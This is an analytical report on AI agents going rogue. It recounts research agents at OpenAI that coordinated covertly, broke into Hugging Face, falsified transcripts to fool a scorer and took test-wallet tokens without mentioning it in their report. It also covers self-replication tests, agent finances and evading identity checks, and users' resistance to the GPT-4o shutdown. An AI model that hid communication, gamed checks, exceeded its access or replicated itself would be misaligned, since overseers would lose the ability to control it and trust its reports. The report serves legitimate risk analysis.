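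The agents' heavy use of the service then crashed it late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the next day found the unauthorised account, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July, they were running a rebuilt version that did not use the shared credentials and blocked the known flaw. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

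Agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt service within minutes of midnight on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board and internet access were available, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising such channels. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of improvising them more obvious to the agents later. Revoking the credentials had removed the agents' access but had not erased what the model learned in training.

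### What 1,200 agents obtained, and what stopped them

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

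The agents were fairly well organised. One that had started the board passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some agents sought out others that had little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the group useful information. Agents sometimes got into conflicts over shared tools.

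On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Starting the next day, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production machines. They copied four private code repositories and went from access to a single machine to administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part.

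The attack slowed on 12 July because a large share of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers do not know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did nothing to stop the attack because it was unaware of it.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer concerned about its data. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) stresses that OpenAI learned of its part in the attack only about a week after the breach.

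Agents were still active on OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, some running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. They could create new credentials at any time, so they didn't need to keep an old one valid. Unusual account activity set off an alert that day. By 20 July, OpenAI had found evidence that connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

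OpenAI's clean-up shows some of what the agents had accumulated. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also stopped the test and blocked it from running again. By 23 July, they had locked away the weights and reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, however, they found one more version still running with little traffic. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

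The overloaded package service exposed the agents in early July, somewhat as the electricity meter would expose the night-shift worker. The alert of 27 June had come eight days earlier, and 22 days before the alert that led OpenAI to the full story. The responders already had evidence of the message board and of agents moving through the network, but they had no reason to think that this was more than a test behaving strangely.

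### A test the agents wanted to pass

The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had longer to work on a task were also more likely to join the board.

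Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many early press reports assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues report that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test never made this check.

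The same worry led agents to tamper with their own logs. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had made the record misstate what it had run. The cases they found were small, obvious trials, though they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

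This fits METR's earlier finding about motive fairly well, since nothing in the record suggests a plan for long-term power. But it weakens the case for expecting only limited damage from an agent that just wants to finish a task. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some gave up their own chance of a passing score to help the group, so interest in their own tasks does not fully explain what they did.

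OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period before 14 July and excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked. The investigators could not question the research model themselves, and they had to rely heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say they disclosed any important removals.

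### How close this came to a rogue deployment

The July agents only partly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI started the runs and supplied the compute, and its staff knew the test was under way. But the staff had not permitted the agents to work together or attack anyone, and for a long time did not understand that this was happening. Although the agents had found lasting credentials and a way to coordinate, they still depended on runs that OpenAI had launched for another purpose, so the attack lost the agents leading it when those runs ended.

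OpenAI had also removed safeguards and allowed some agents to reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. In its early experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test fell by a factor of more than 100 when they were given the instructions OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The incident is therefore better evidence of what capable agents can do when nobody is watching closely than of how often agents in everyday use would try it.

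The incident is also weak evidence about whether agents could hide from people, because these agents hardly tried. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. In late August 2026, she expected the most capable agents to be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment within about six months. She described the incident as more than halfway from the cheating of early 2026 to a full AI takeover, and stressed that this was her personal view.

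Her forecast requires agents to improve quickly at concealing misbehaviour, which they had recently been bad at. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, wrote in October that current AIs still seemed relatively poor at hiding it from human reviewers, and that recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Both could be right. The agents that learned to falsify small parts of their transcripts were trying to fool a machine, but human reviewers might have relied on the same transcripts.

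METR planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026 but appears not to have published a second round by early December. Its later work on Anthropic was narrower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own internal report and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but that report examined how much AI was speeding up research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

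GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) notes that the heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It recommends that these evaluators examine what internal agents are allowed to do and who monitors them, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a pre-release test of it might never have taken place.

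## AI agents outside a firm: rented compute, money and identity

An agent inside an AI company runs on chips that the company has already paid for. If it left, it would have to find its own chips, and if it rented them, it would owe rent whether or not it earned any money.

An agent on its own would need a model, either as a copy of the weights or through an account with a company that runs models for customers. If it held the weights, it would also need chips that can run them. It would need an income to pay for these, a payment method its suppliers accept, and an identity or a human helper wherever a supplier insists on dealing with a person.

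An agent that wanted to keep running as one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models would have to steal the weights, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An agent could also leave with only its instructions, its notes and the program that connects it to its tools, and buy a model's answers one request at a time. That takes little money to start, but the company selling the answers can read the requests and close the account.

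### A monthly budget

Chips are the largest cost, and the number an agent needs depends mostly on the size of the model. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on two Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which would just fit on 13 of these chips. Running the model also takes memory, and providers often rent out the chips in servers of eight, so the budget below allows for 16.

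The budget assumes that each chip rents for 3 dollars an hour and runs continuously for a 730-hour month. It also assumes an extra 10 percent of the rent for storage, network traffic and paid tools, then another 3 percent for the cost of making payments. Rents differ between providers, but the totals are proportional to the rent, so they would fall by a third at 2 dollars an hour and double at 6.

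| Monthly cost in dollars | 122 billion parameters, 2 chips | 1 trillion parameters, 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rent | 4,380 | 35,040 |
| Storage, network, tools | 438 | 3,504 |
| Payment costs | 145 | 1,156 |
| Total | 4,963 | 39,700 |

One copy of a model can answer many requests at once, so either budget could support a small team of agents. An agent that pays per request could spend less. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company MiniMax of about a dollar an hour, or 730 dollars a month, for running its M2.5 model. A closed frontier model could cost far more. If its weights filled 5,000 gigabytes, it would need eight servers, which would rent for about 140,000 dollars a month.

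These are small sums for someone who steals from a firm. The founder's 2 million dollars would keep the trillion-parameter model running for about four years. Earning the money is harder. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about 200 dollars in a week, which would cover less than a fifth of the smaller budget. They also cite a 2025 test in which one leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of a set of freelance work to a professional standard. Agents have improved since then, but their record was still poor in early 2026. In METR's money-making exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing with the 5,000 dollars it was given, which would have paid for the smaller model for a month.

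An agent doesn't need to be good at every kind of work, though. Qu and colleagues point out that it could survive on one narrow task that pays, or on irregular income. They also worry that an agent under pressure to earn would find that spam and phishing pay better than honest work.

An experimental AI agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency on graphics chips meant for its own training, without being told to, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. ROME could come out ahead because somebody else was paying for the chips. Mining is unlikely to support an agent that rents its chips, because if it reliably earned more than the rent, the company that owns them would mine with them itself.

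### The case that no barrier is decisive

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) was an early study of whether anything would stop agents from spreading on their own, and it found no decisive barrier. In rogue replication, agents outside anyone's control get money and machines and use them to run more copies of themselves. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

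The case does not depend on the agent having superhuman abilities. Sellers all over the world offer suitable chips, including the gaming chips in ordinary shops, and some ask customers few questions. An agent that cannot satisfy one seller could pay a person to buy for it, or pose as an AI start-up. It could then spread its copies over many small sites, each holding little information about the others, so the police who find one do not find the rest. Governments have struggled for years to eliminate criminal and insurgent networks organised this way.

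The main objection is that running more copies means more rent, traffic and payments for somebody to notice. The police may find it hard to stop an agent from making money through fraud, but they could have more success stopping it from spending that money on chips. Agents could therefore be hard to eliminate and still have far less compute than the companies and governments looking for them. How much harm they could do from that position depends on abilities well beyond copying files and paying rent.

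### What the tests found, stage by stage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an agent would need to copy itself. The tests cover obtaining weights and compute, setting up a copy on that compute and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 tracks 11 of the tests over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

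The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining compute and money, but struggled to set up copies of themselves and keep them running. The tests included buying compute from a cloud provider and passing a financial service's identity checks, so an agent's lack of a passport may be less of an obstacle than one would expect. But the tests simplified the real steps, and AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world.

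A real agent has to complete the stages in sequence. If it had an independent 60 percent chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. That is reassuring if a failed attempt gets the agent caught, but an agent that can start again after each failure has a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence from start to finish in 2026. They told each model to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. The table gives their success rates, first excluding runs in which the model refused, then counting refusals as failures.

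| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 33% | 27% |

The models improved markedly within each family. The smallest model in the table needed only one chip. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and, after a single instruction, copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next server and set up its successor. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

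The servers were easy targets, each with a single simple flaw and no further defences, and the researchers had supplied machines with suitable chips. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights instead of copying themselves, because they have no access to their own. That would not preserve an agent that wanted to survive, although it might satisfy one that only wanted a task continued.

An agent that breaks into servers pays no rent, so the monthly budget would not limit it. But a server's owner may notice that somebody else is using the chips.

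Small models could eventually do without data centres. In October 2026, Anthropic said small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves between household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, but that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it. Models below that size are the most likely to fit on a small device, so the forecast depends on small models continuing to improve.

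A more cautious review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", its lowest grade. The review found one study that supported autonomous replication and one, the original RepliBench paper, that gave evidence against it. Neither showed an agent replicating for long without help while also having to find resources and avoid detection.

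The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so its rating is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Palisade's results fill part of the gap that Uuk and colleagues identified, since a model has now completed the whole sequence without help. But nobody has published a test in which an agent had to cover its own expenses for months while people tried to shut it down.

It also matters whether models that can replicate would try to. AISI had not yet seen evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In Palisade's experiments, the researchers asked for the copies.

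Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release.

### Self-sovereign agents

Some people might build an agent to survive on its own. Qu and colleagues call an AI system a "self-sovereign agent" if it earns enough to keep itself running without continuing human help and can move or copy itself when a host shuts it down. They think such agents are possible in the near term. In their main example, the agent does paid work online, receives cryptocurrency in a wallet it controls, and spends the money on model access and servers.

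Such an agent does not necessarily seek control. Qu and colleagues consider only agents whose goals come from a developer, who may have launched them for profit or as an experiment. The developer gave these agents their independence but may be unable to take it back.

They describe a progression in which an agent first becomes able to pay for itself and later to survive a shutdown. It pays for itself when

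expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

over some period, such as a week. The monthly budget above leaves out failed attempts, which could matter a lot. If half of an agent's jobs go unpaid, the other half have to cover the cost of all of them.

An agent with plenty of money still runs on somebody's server, and the server's administrator can shut it down. Qu and colleagues concede that this holds for an agent that only pays for itself, whatever its balance. They argue that a more capable agent would keep copies elsewhere and spend its money replacing any it lost. It would persist as long as it set up new copies faster than others took them down.

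Suppose a copy survives for ten weeks on average. If it sets up a new copy every eight weeks, it leaves an average of 1.25 successors, and the population grows by a quarter each generation. If it sets one up only every 12 weeks, it leaves about 0.83 successors, and the population eventually dies out. Shutdowns also make it harder to break even. An agent that pays $5,000 in advance for a month on a server and loses it after a week has to recover the full amount from that week's earnings.

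So the agent would depend less on any one administrator, but it would still need a steady supply of hosts willing to run it. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments would make self-sovereign agents rarer but not prevent them altogether. That seems right, though if their population keeps shrinking, they will eventually die out.

Supporters of blockchains go further and propose storing the agent on one. A blockchain is a shared record that thousands of computers maintain together, so no single administrator can delete a program stored on it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes an agent on a blockchain that cannot die and can only go bankrupt. It freezes when its wallet is empty, and anyone can revive it by topping up the wallet, even decades later.

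This is more convincing for the wallet than for the model. A large model has to run on particular chips in a particular building. Some chips have a sealed area that hides an agent's keys from the machine's owner, and Hu and Fangting treat this as part of what makes such agents unstoppable. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write that these sealed areas keep data secret and protect programs from tampering, but they describe constant availability as a feature of blockchains. The owner may be unable to read the agent's keys but can still unplug the machine. Somebody would then have to provide another, and the agent's money could help only if enough were left.

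### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, a public experiment launched in 2024, gave language-model agents their own wallets and social media accounts. The agents issued crypto tokens to fund their running costs, and successful ones produced successors. A study summarised by Hu and Fangting found that some lines of agents survived and others died out under market pressure. Agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and their descendants came to behave differently from one another.

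The experiment shows that agents can hold money and pay their own running costs, at least while people want to buy their tokens. It is weaker evidence that they can earn a living, because buyers of such tokens are usually betting that the price will rise rather than paying for work, and interest in any one token may not last. Qu and colleagues note that most systems of this kind depend on issuing tokens and that a platform could cut off this income by changing its rules. The extinctions also suggest that an agent can fail without anyone shutting it down.

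### Why an AI cannot open a bank account

A bank account is a contract, and a bank can make one only with a human or an organisation that the law treats as a person, such as a company. An AI system is neither, so it cannot own the money in an account, sign for a loan or sue a bank that closes the account. When an AI causes harm, courts look for the people behind it. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case over a teenager's suicide, in which a federal judge allowed claims against a chatbot's developers to go ahead.

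A company can open a bank account, but somebody has to register the company, and the bank is supposed to identify its beneficial owner, who has to be human. An agent would therefore need a nominee because it has no legal identity, whereas the founder might use one to hide her name. An investigator who traces the founder's nominees may eventually reach her, but may find nobody else to arrest after tracing the agent's nominee.

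The agent would also have to trust its helper. The account legally belongs to the helper or to the company, and a helper who empties it runs little risk, since the agent can hardly go to the police. The agent could spread its money among several helpers, but each additional helper might reveal the arrangement.

Finding helpers may not be very hard. In the 2020–21 shell-company experiment, one approach in ten led to an offer to provide a company without requiring identity documents, and an AI agent can send a hundred e-mails for very little money. Qu and colleagues mention a website, RentaHuman, through which agents can already hire people for physical tasks. In one of Hu and Fangting's fictional scenarios, an agent invents a person, pays real people to pass the biometric checks, and registers the invented person as its lawful owner.

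Cryptocurrency does not require a bank. Allen and colleagues note that people and programs can open crypto accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. Whoever holds an account's secret key can spend its funds. Some sellers of model access and cloud servers accept crypto, according to Qu and colleagues. But Allen and colleagues find that it is not widely used for payments, so an agent paid in crypto would have a limited choice of suppliers. If the agent exchanged it for dollars, it would usually face a customer check again.

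Payment companies are making it easier for agents to pay without a person approving each purchase. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main systems as of early 2026. The most mature, the Machine Payments Protocol from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, was already in use. The crypto exchange Coinbase's system, which lets an agent pay a website for each request, had early adopters, and several others were still drafts or proposals. The sums were small. The paper cites an unaudited figure of just over 3 million dollars in payments between agents on one platform. These systems mostly serve agents that work for a person or a company, but a seller who gets used to dealing with agents may also ask fewer questions of one that works for nobody.

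Lawmakers could give agents a limited legal identity. Qu and colleagues discuss a version in which a victim could sue an agent and a court could fine it or make it carry insurance, but the agent would not have human rights. They warn that people could use such an agent as a shield, letting it take the blame for harm they profit from. They therefore prefer that the agent's assets be used to pay for the harm it does, while its builders and beneficiaries remain liable too.

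### The test wallet

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model used a crypto account without permission. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that a prompt had told the model to update a crypto trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Sepolia charges fees in test tokens, but the prompt gave the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens.

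The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it wrote a program to check 362 wallet addresses linked to recovery phrases that had become public. A recovery phrase is a set of words that works as the password to a crypto account. One account held enough tokens to cover the fees, so the model used it and finished the task.

Very little was at stake, because test tokens have little real-world value. The model spent them on the job it had been given, and there was no sign that it wanted to pay for its own running or leave OpenAI's machines. Its written reasoning shows that it considered whether it was allowed to use the account and decided that it was, because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. OpenAI's report treats this reasoning as the main risk, since the model substituted its own judgement about harm for the account holder's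 permission.

The same method would work on an account with real money in it. A thief who learns the founder's bank password still has to get past the bank, which can question or reverse a payment. With a crypto account, the recovery phrase is usually enough to take the money, so an agent that is good at finding credentials could also get money this way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face two weeks later also started with credentials that somebody had left in public.

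The model did not mention the spending in its final report. OpenAI found out on 25 September, three months later, when it audited earlier runs.

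## Which human needs carry over to AI agents and which do not

Some of the founder's needs have a close counterpart for an AI agent, while others have none.

| What the founder needs | What it does for her | What could do the same for an AI agent | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A haven | Puts money beyond her victims' reach | Compute its developer does not control | Money can sit still, but a running agent uses chips and power every hour |
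| A favourable court ruling | Makes banks and buyers treat the money as hers | Working credentials, or a reviewer who accepts its explanation | Overseers can revoke a credential in seconds |
| A political protector | Stops investigators and prosecutors | Persistence, or people who object to its shutdown | Spare copies need no friend in office |
| Something to buy | Gives her a reason to steal | Perhaps a task to finish | Nobody can take an agent's motive for granted |
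| Freedom from prison | Lets her enjoy the money | Continued access to machines | Loss of access stops an agent but may not frighten it |
| Heirs | Let the fortune outlast her | Copies or later models | A copy can run beside the original, and a later model may have other aims |

### Money at rest and agents at work

The founder can leave $2 million in an offshore account for a decade and pay only a few yearly fees. An agent has to pay to keep running, and the same $2 million would run the trillion-parameter model for only about four years.

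An AI agent's closest equivalent to money in a haven is a copy of its weights on a rented disk. Storing 1,000 gigabytes costs only tens of dollars a month, and the file can stay there for years. But the copy does nothing until a person or another program loads it onto enough chips, and running it incurs hourly charges.

A haven also gives the founder protection that rented chips usually don't give an agent. Her victims may know which company holds the money and still fail to recover it, because the local judges won't help them. A cloud provider has little reason to shelter a runaway agent and can switch off the machine once somebody reports the agent, so the agent mostly depends on going unnoticed. That would change if the owner of the chips wanted the agent to run, as a criminal group or a hostile government might.

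### Court rulings, credentials and lenient reviewers

A court judgment lets others, such as the founder's banker, go along with an act without looking into it. A password works the same way, because a server accepts any request that comes with the right one.

A judgment in the founder's favour stays in force even if newspapers explain how she overcharged the pump maker, and a higher court may take years to reverse it. A stolen credential, by contrast, is useful only until somebody discovers the theft. OpenAI's staff revoked their agents' credentials on the day they found the unauthorised account, although the agents soon found another way in.

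A person who reviews what an agent has done or wants to do is the closer match to a lenient court. The judge in the founder's case asks whether the pump maker had a business reason to buy castings. A reviewer at an AI company asks whether the agent's action makes sense for its task. OpenAI's on-call staff asked this after the alert of 27 June 2026 and let the hacking test continue. Nobody bribed them, and their question was sensible but not strict enough.

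In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) give the example of an AI system that tells the person in charge of computer access that it can't do its job without wider permissions. That person can't easily refuse, because the claim may be true. Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer, an AI researcher, also recount an experiment in which a language model traded on an inside tip about a share and gave its manager a different reason for the trade. They doubt that the model meant to deceive as a person would, but a manager who read only its report would have been misled either way.

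A reviewer's leniency is easier to fix than a court's, because an employer can give its reviewers a stricter test to apply within a day, while legislators may need years to add a duty of loyalty to company law. The number of requests is more likely to be the problem. A reviewer may have to check hundreds of actions by agents in a morning, whereas a judge hears the founder's case once and at length.

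For an AI agent, the equivalent of a bribed judge is control of the records. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) divided ten AI agents in a simulated town among three organisations and let one organisation keep the only record of what happened. In some runs, the researchers programmed that organisation to cheat. It upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints and all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. An agent that controlled its company's logs would be in a similar position and would not need a lenient reviewer.

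### Friends who object to a shutdown

A founder's protector helps by influencing people. An AI agent could persist without anyone's goodwill by keeping spare copies and accounts that survive a clean-up. But it could also have something like a protector if enough people did not want it shut down.

People might keep an AI agent running because they depend on it. Kolt points out that ending an agent's work can be costly or impractical when a great deal depends on it. An accounts department that can't close its books without the agent will ask to keep it for another month. People might also be fond of the agent.

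OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o has tested both kinds of protection. On 7 August 2025, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the old model for most users. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and within days OpenAI gave paying users the old model back. GPT-4o was an ordinary chatbot model, so the case is evidence only about whether users' wishes can keep a model running, not about control-seeking.

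*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from roughly that first week. About 27 percent expressed attachment, often describing GPT-4o as a companion. About 13 percent described dependence, including that of a creative professional who had used the model as a business partner. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent most users, but they were apparently enough to get the decision reversed.

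The second protest failed. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than during the first protest in August 2025.

OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It was now retiring the model because it had added more warmth to newer ones and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts people on free accounts, who could not select the model, the share was higher among those who could, though most customers had evidently switched to other models.

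The change in those six months, then, was that OpenAI had built a substitute, though many supporters did not accept it as one. Wu found that 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said nothing else was an adequate replacement. But the decision was OpenAI's, and the company had also kept a good deal of control during the reprieve. From September 2025, it could move a sensitive conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked.

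OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* similarly offers a limited transition period to organisations whose work relies on an older model. GPT-4o also stayed available to software developers through a separate interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access. Users showed the same kind of distress when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, according to Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

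So users' dependence and attachment delayed GPT-4o's retirement. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports the campaign's latest demand, a supporter's proposal in October that OpenAI release the retired model's weights. The supporter complained that the company considered them too outdated to keep in service but too valuable to give away. Once thousands of people had downloaded the weights, OpenAI could not recall them, whereas it can end a reprieve at any time. A control-seeking agent with devoted users would therefore gain more if they campaigned for the release of its weights than for another six months of service.

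An agent might be able to bring about such a campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to its users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This is a concern about how training might shape users' behaviour, and GPT-4o's case shows at least that users' attachment to a model can be real and lasting.

The GPT-4o case is a mild test, because OpenAI was retiring an ageing product with two weeks' notice. A company that believed a model was dangerous would probably give complaints less weight, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no public users to complain. But an army or a hospital would have more influence than chatbot users. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US military's AI platform had over 1.3 million users by mid-2026. Most such customers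 need a working model and don't much care which one, so their dependence would protect a particular model only until a replacement was available.

### An agent with nothing to buy

The founder wants 2 million dollars for what she can do with it outside the firm. An AI agent has no private life to pay for and can use compute where it finds it.

In the cost-of-theft model, an AI agent's ownership share *a* is 0, so its best diversion is *s* = 1/*k*. With *k* at 3.5, the agent takes about 29 percent, compared with the founder's 20, so her stake did not restrain her much at that level of protection.

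The 29 percent is not a forecast. La Porta and colleagues count each diverted dollar as worth a full dollar to the person who takes it, before the costs of taking it. That is a safe assumption about people. Applied to an AI agent, it assumes the very motive that is in dispute. The model can be extended by letting *v* stand for what a diverted dollar, or a dollar's worth of compute, is worth to the taker. The best diversion is then

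*s* = (*v* − *a*)/*k*

and nothing at all if *v* is no greater than *a*. The founder's *v* is 1.

The value of *k* may not carry over either. For the founder, *k* includes her fear of punishment. If that fear accounts for 2 of her *k* of 3.5, an agent indifferent to punishment would have a *k* of 1.5.

| Share diverted | *k* = 3.5 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder with 30 percent of the shares, *v* = 1 | 20% | 47% |
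| Agent with no shares, *v* = 1 | 29% | 67% |
| Agent with no shares, *v* = 0.1 | 3% | 7% |
| Agent with no shares, *v* = 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the model, an agent that has no use for extra resources takes none, however easy they are to take. An agent that wants them as much as the founder wants money takes two-thirds if nothing deters it. The model can't determine which kind of agent a company has.

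It also treats *v* as fixed, which fits a power-seeking agent better than one trying to finish a task. Suppose an agent could complete its task with an extra 5 percent of the company's compute. Any compute beyond that would be worth nothing to it, so it would stop at 5 percent even where the formula would allow 29.

Most human employees own no shares in their employer, and few steal on anything like this scale. They have consciences and stand to lose their wages. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* considers making an AI's best honest option more attractive, which, like a wage, would leave it with less to gain from going rogue. That could work on an agent with a high *v* if its developer knew what the agent valued and the agent believed the offer.

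### Punishment without a body

Prison deters people who might commit a crime and keeps those who already have from committing another. Deterrence is hard to reproduce for an AI agent. Kolt observes that AI agents don't by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds it unclear what punishment means for something without a body. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that penalties change people's conduct through their bodies, assets and feelings, and concludes that penalizing an AI agent after the fact has no demonstrated effect on what it does next.

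Legal scholars have proposed substitutes for human punishments. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's wish to punish AI, mentions deletion instead of execution and useful work instead of a fine. It also mentions doubts about whether such penalties would satisfy anyone or have any effect.

The confining part carries over much better. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests controlling an AI's access to networks, giving it accounts that stop working when the money runs out, and making it pay for compute. The paper calls these sanctions, but cutting off an agent's network access restricts it whether or not it minds the loss.

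Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested deterrence in their simulated town, where the agents, all running on Grok models, could intimidate, punch and rob one another. In one study, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and the researchers' software sanctioned the offender if the report was proven. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent committed another crime, typically within one hour of game time. Nearly all the other sanctions came too close to the end of a run to tell whether the agent would have reoffended.

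One agent received 54 of those sanctions. The researchers had instructed it in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Such sanctions will not deter an agent that is looking for conflict.

The other agents may have been different. In an earlier study, they committed 39 crimes across five runs when nobody enforced the rules. They committed 18 in five runs with sanctions, and 9 in five more where a signed record supplied the proof. The evidence is thin because the numbers are small, runs with identical rules varied widely, and the researchers designed the record-keeping system they were testing. But it suggests that a threat might influence an agent that nobody had told to cause trouble.

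*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that an agent with a goal needs resources to reach it, and that every agent needs compute. A competent agent will therefore obey a rule if it would lose more resources than it gained by breaking it, even if it feels no fear or shame.

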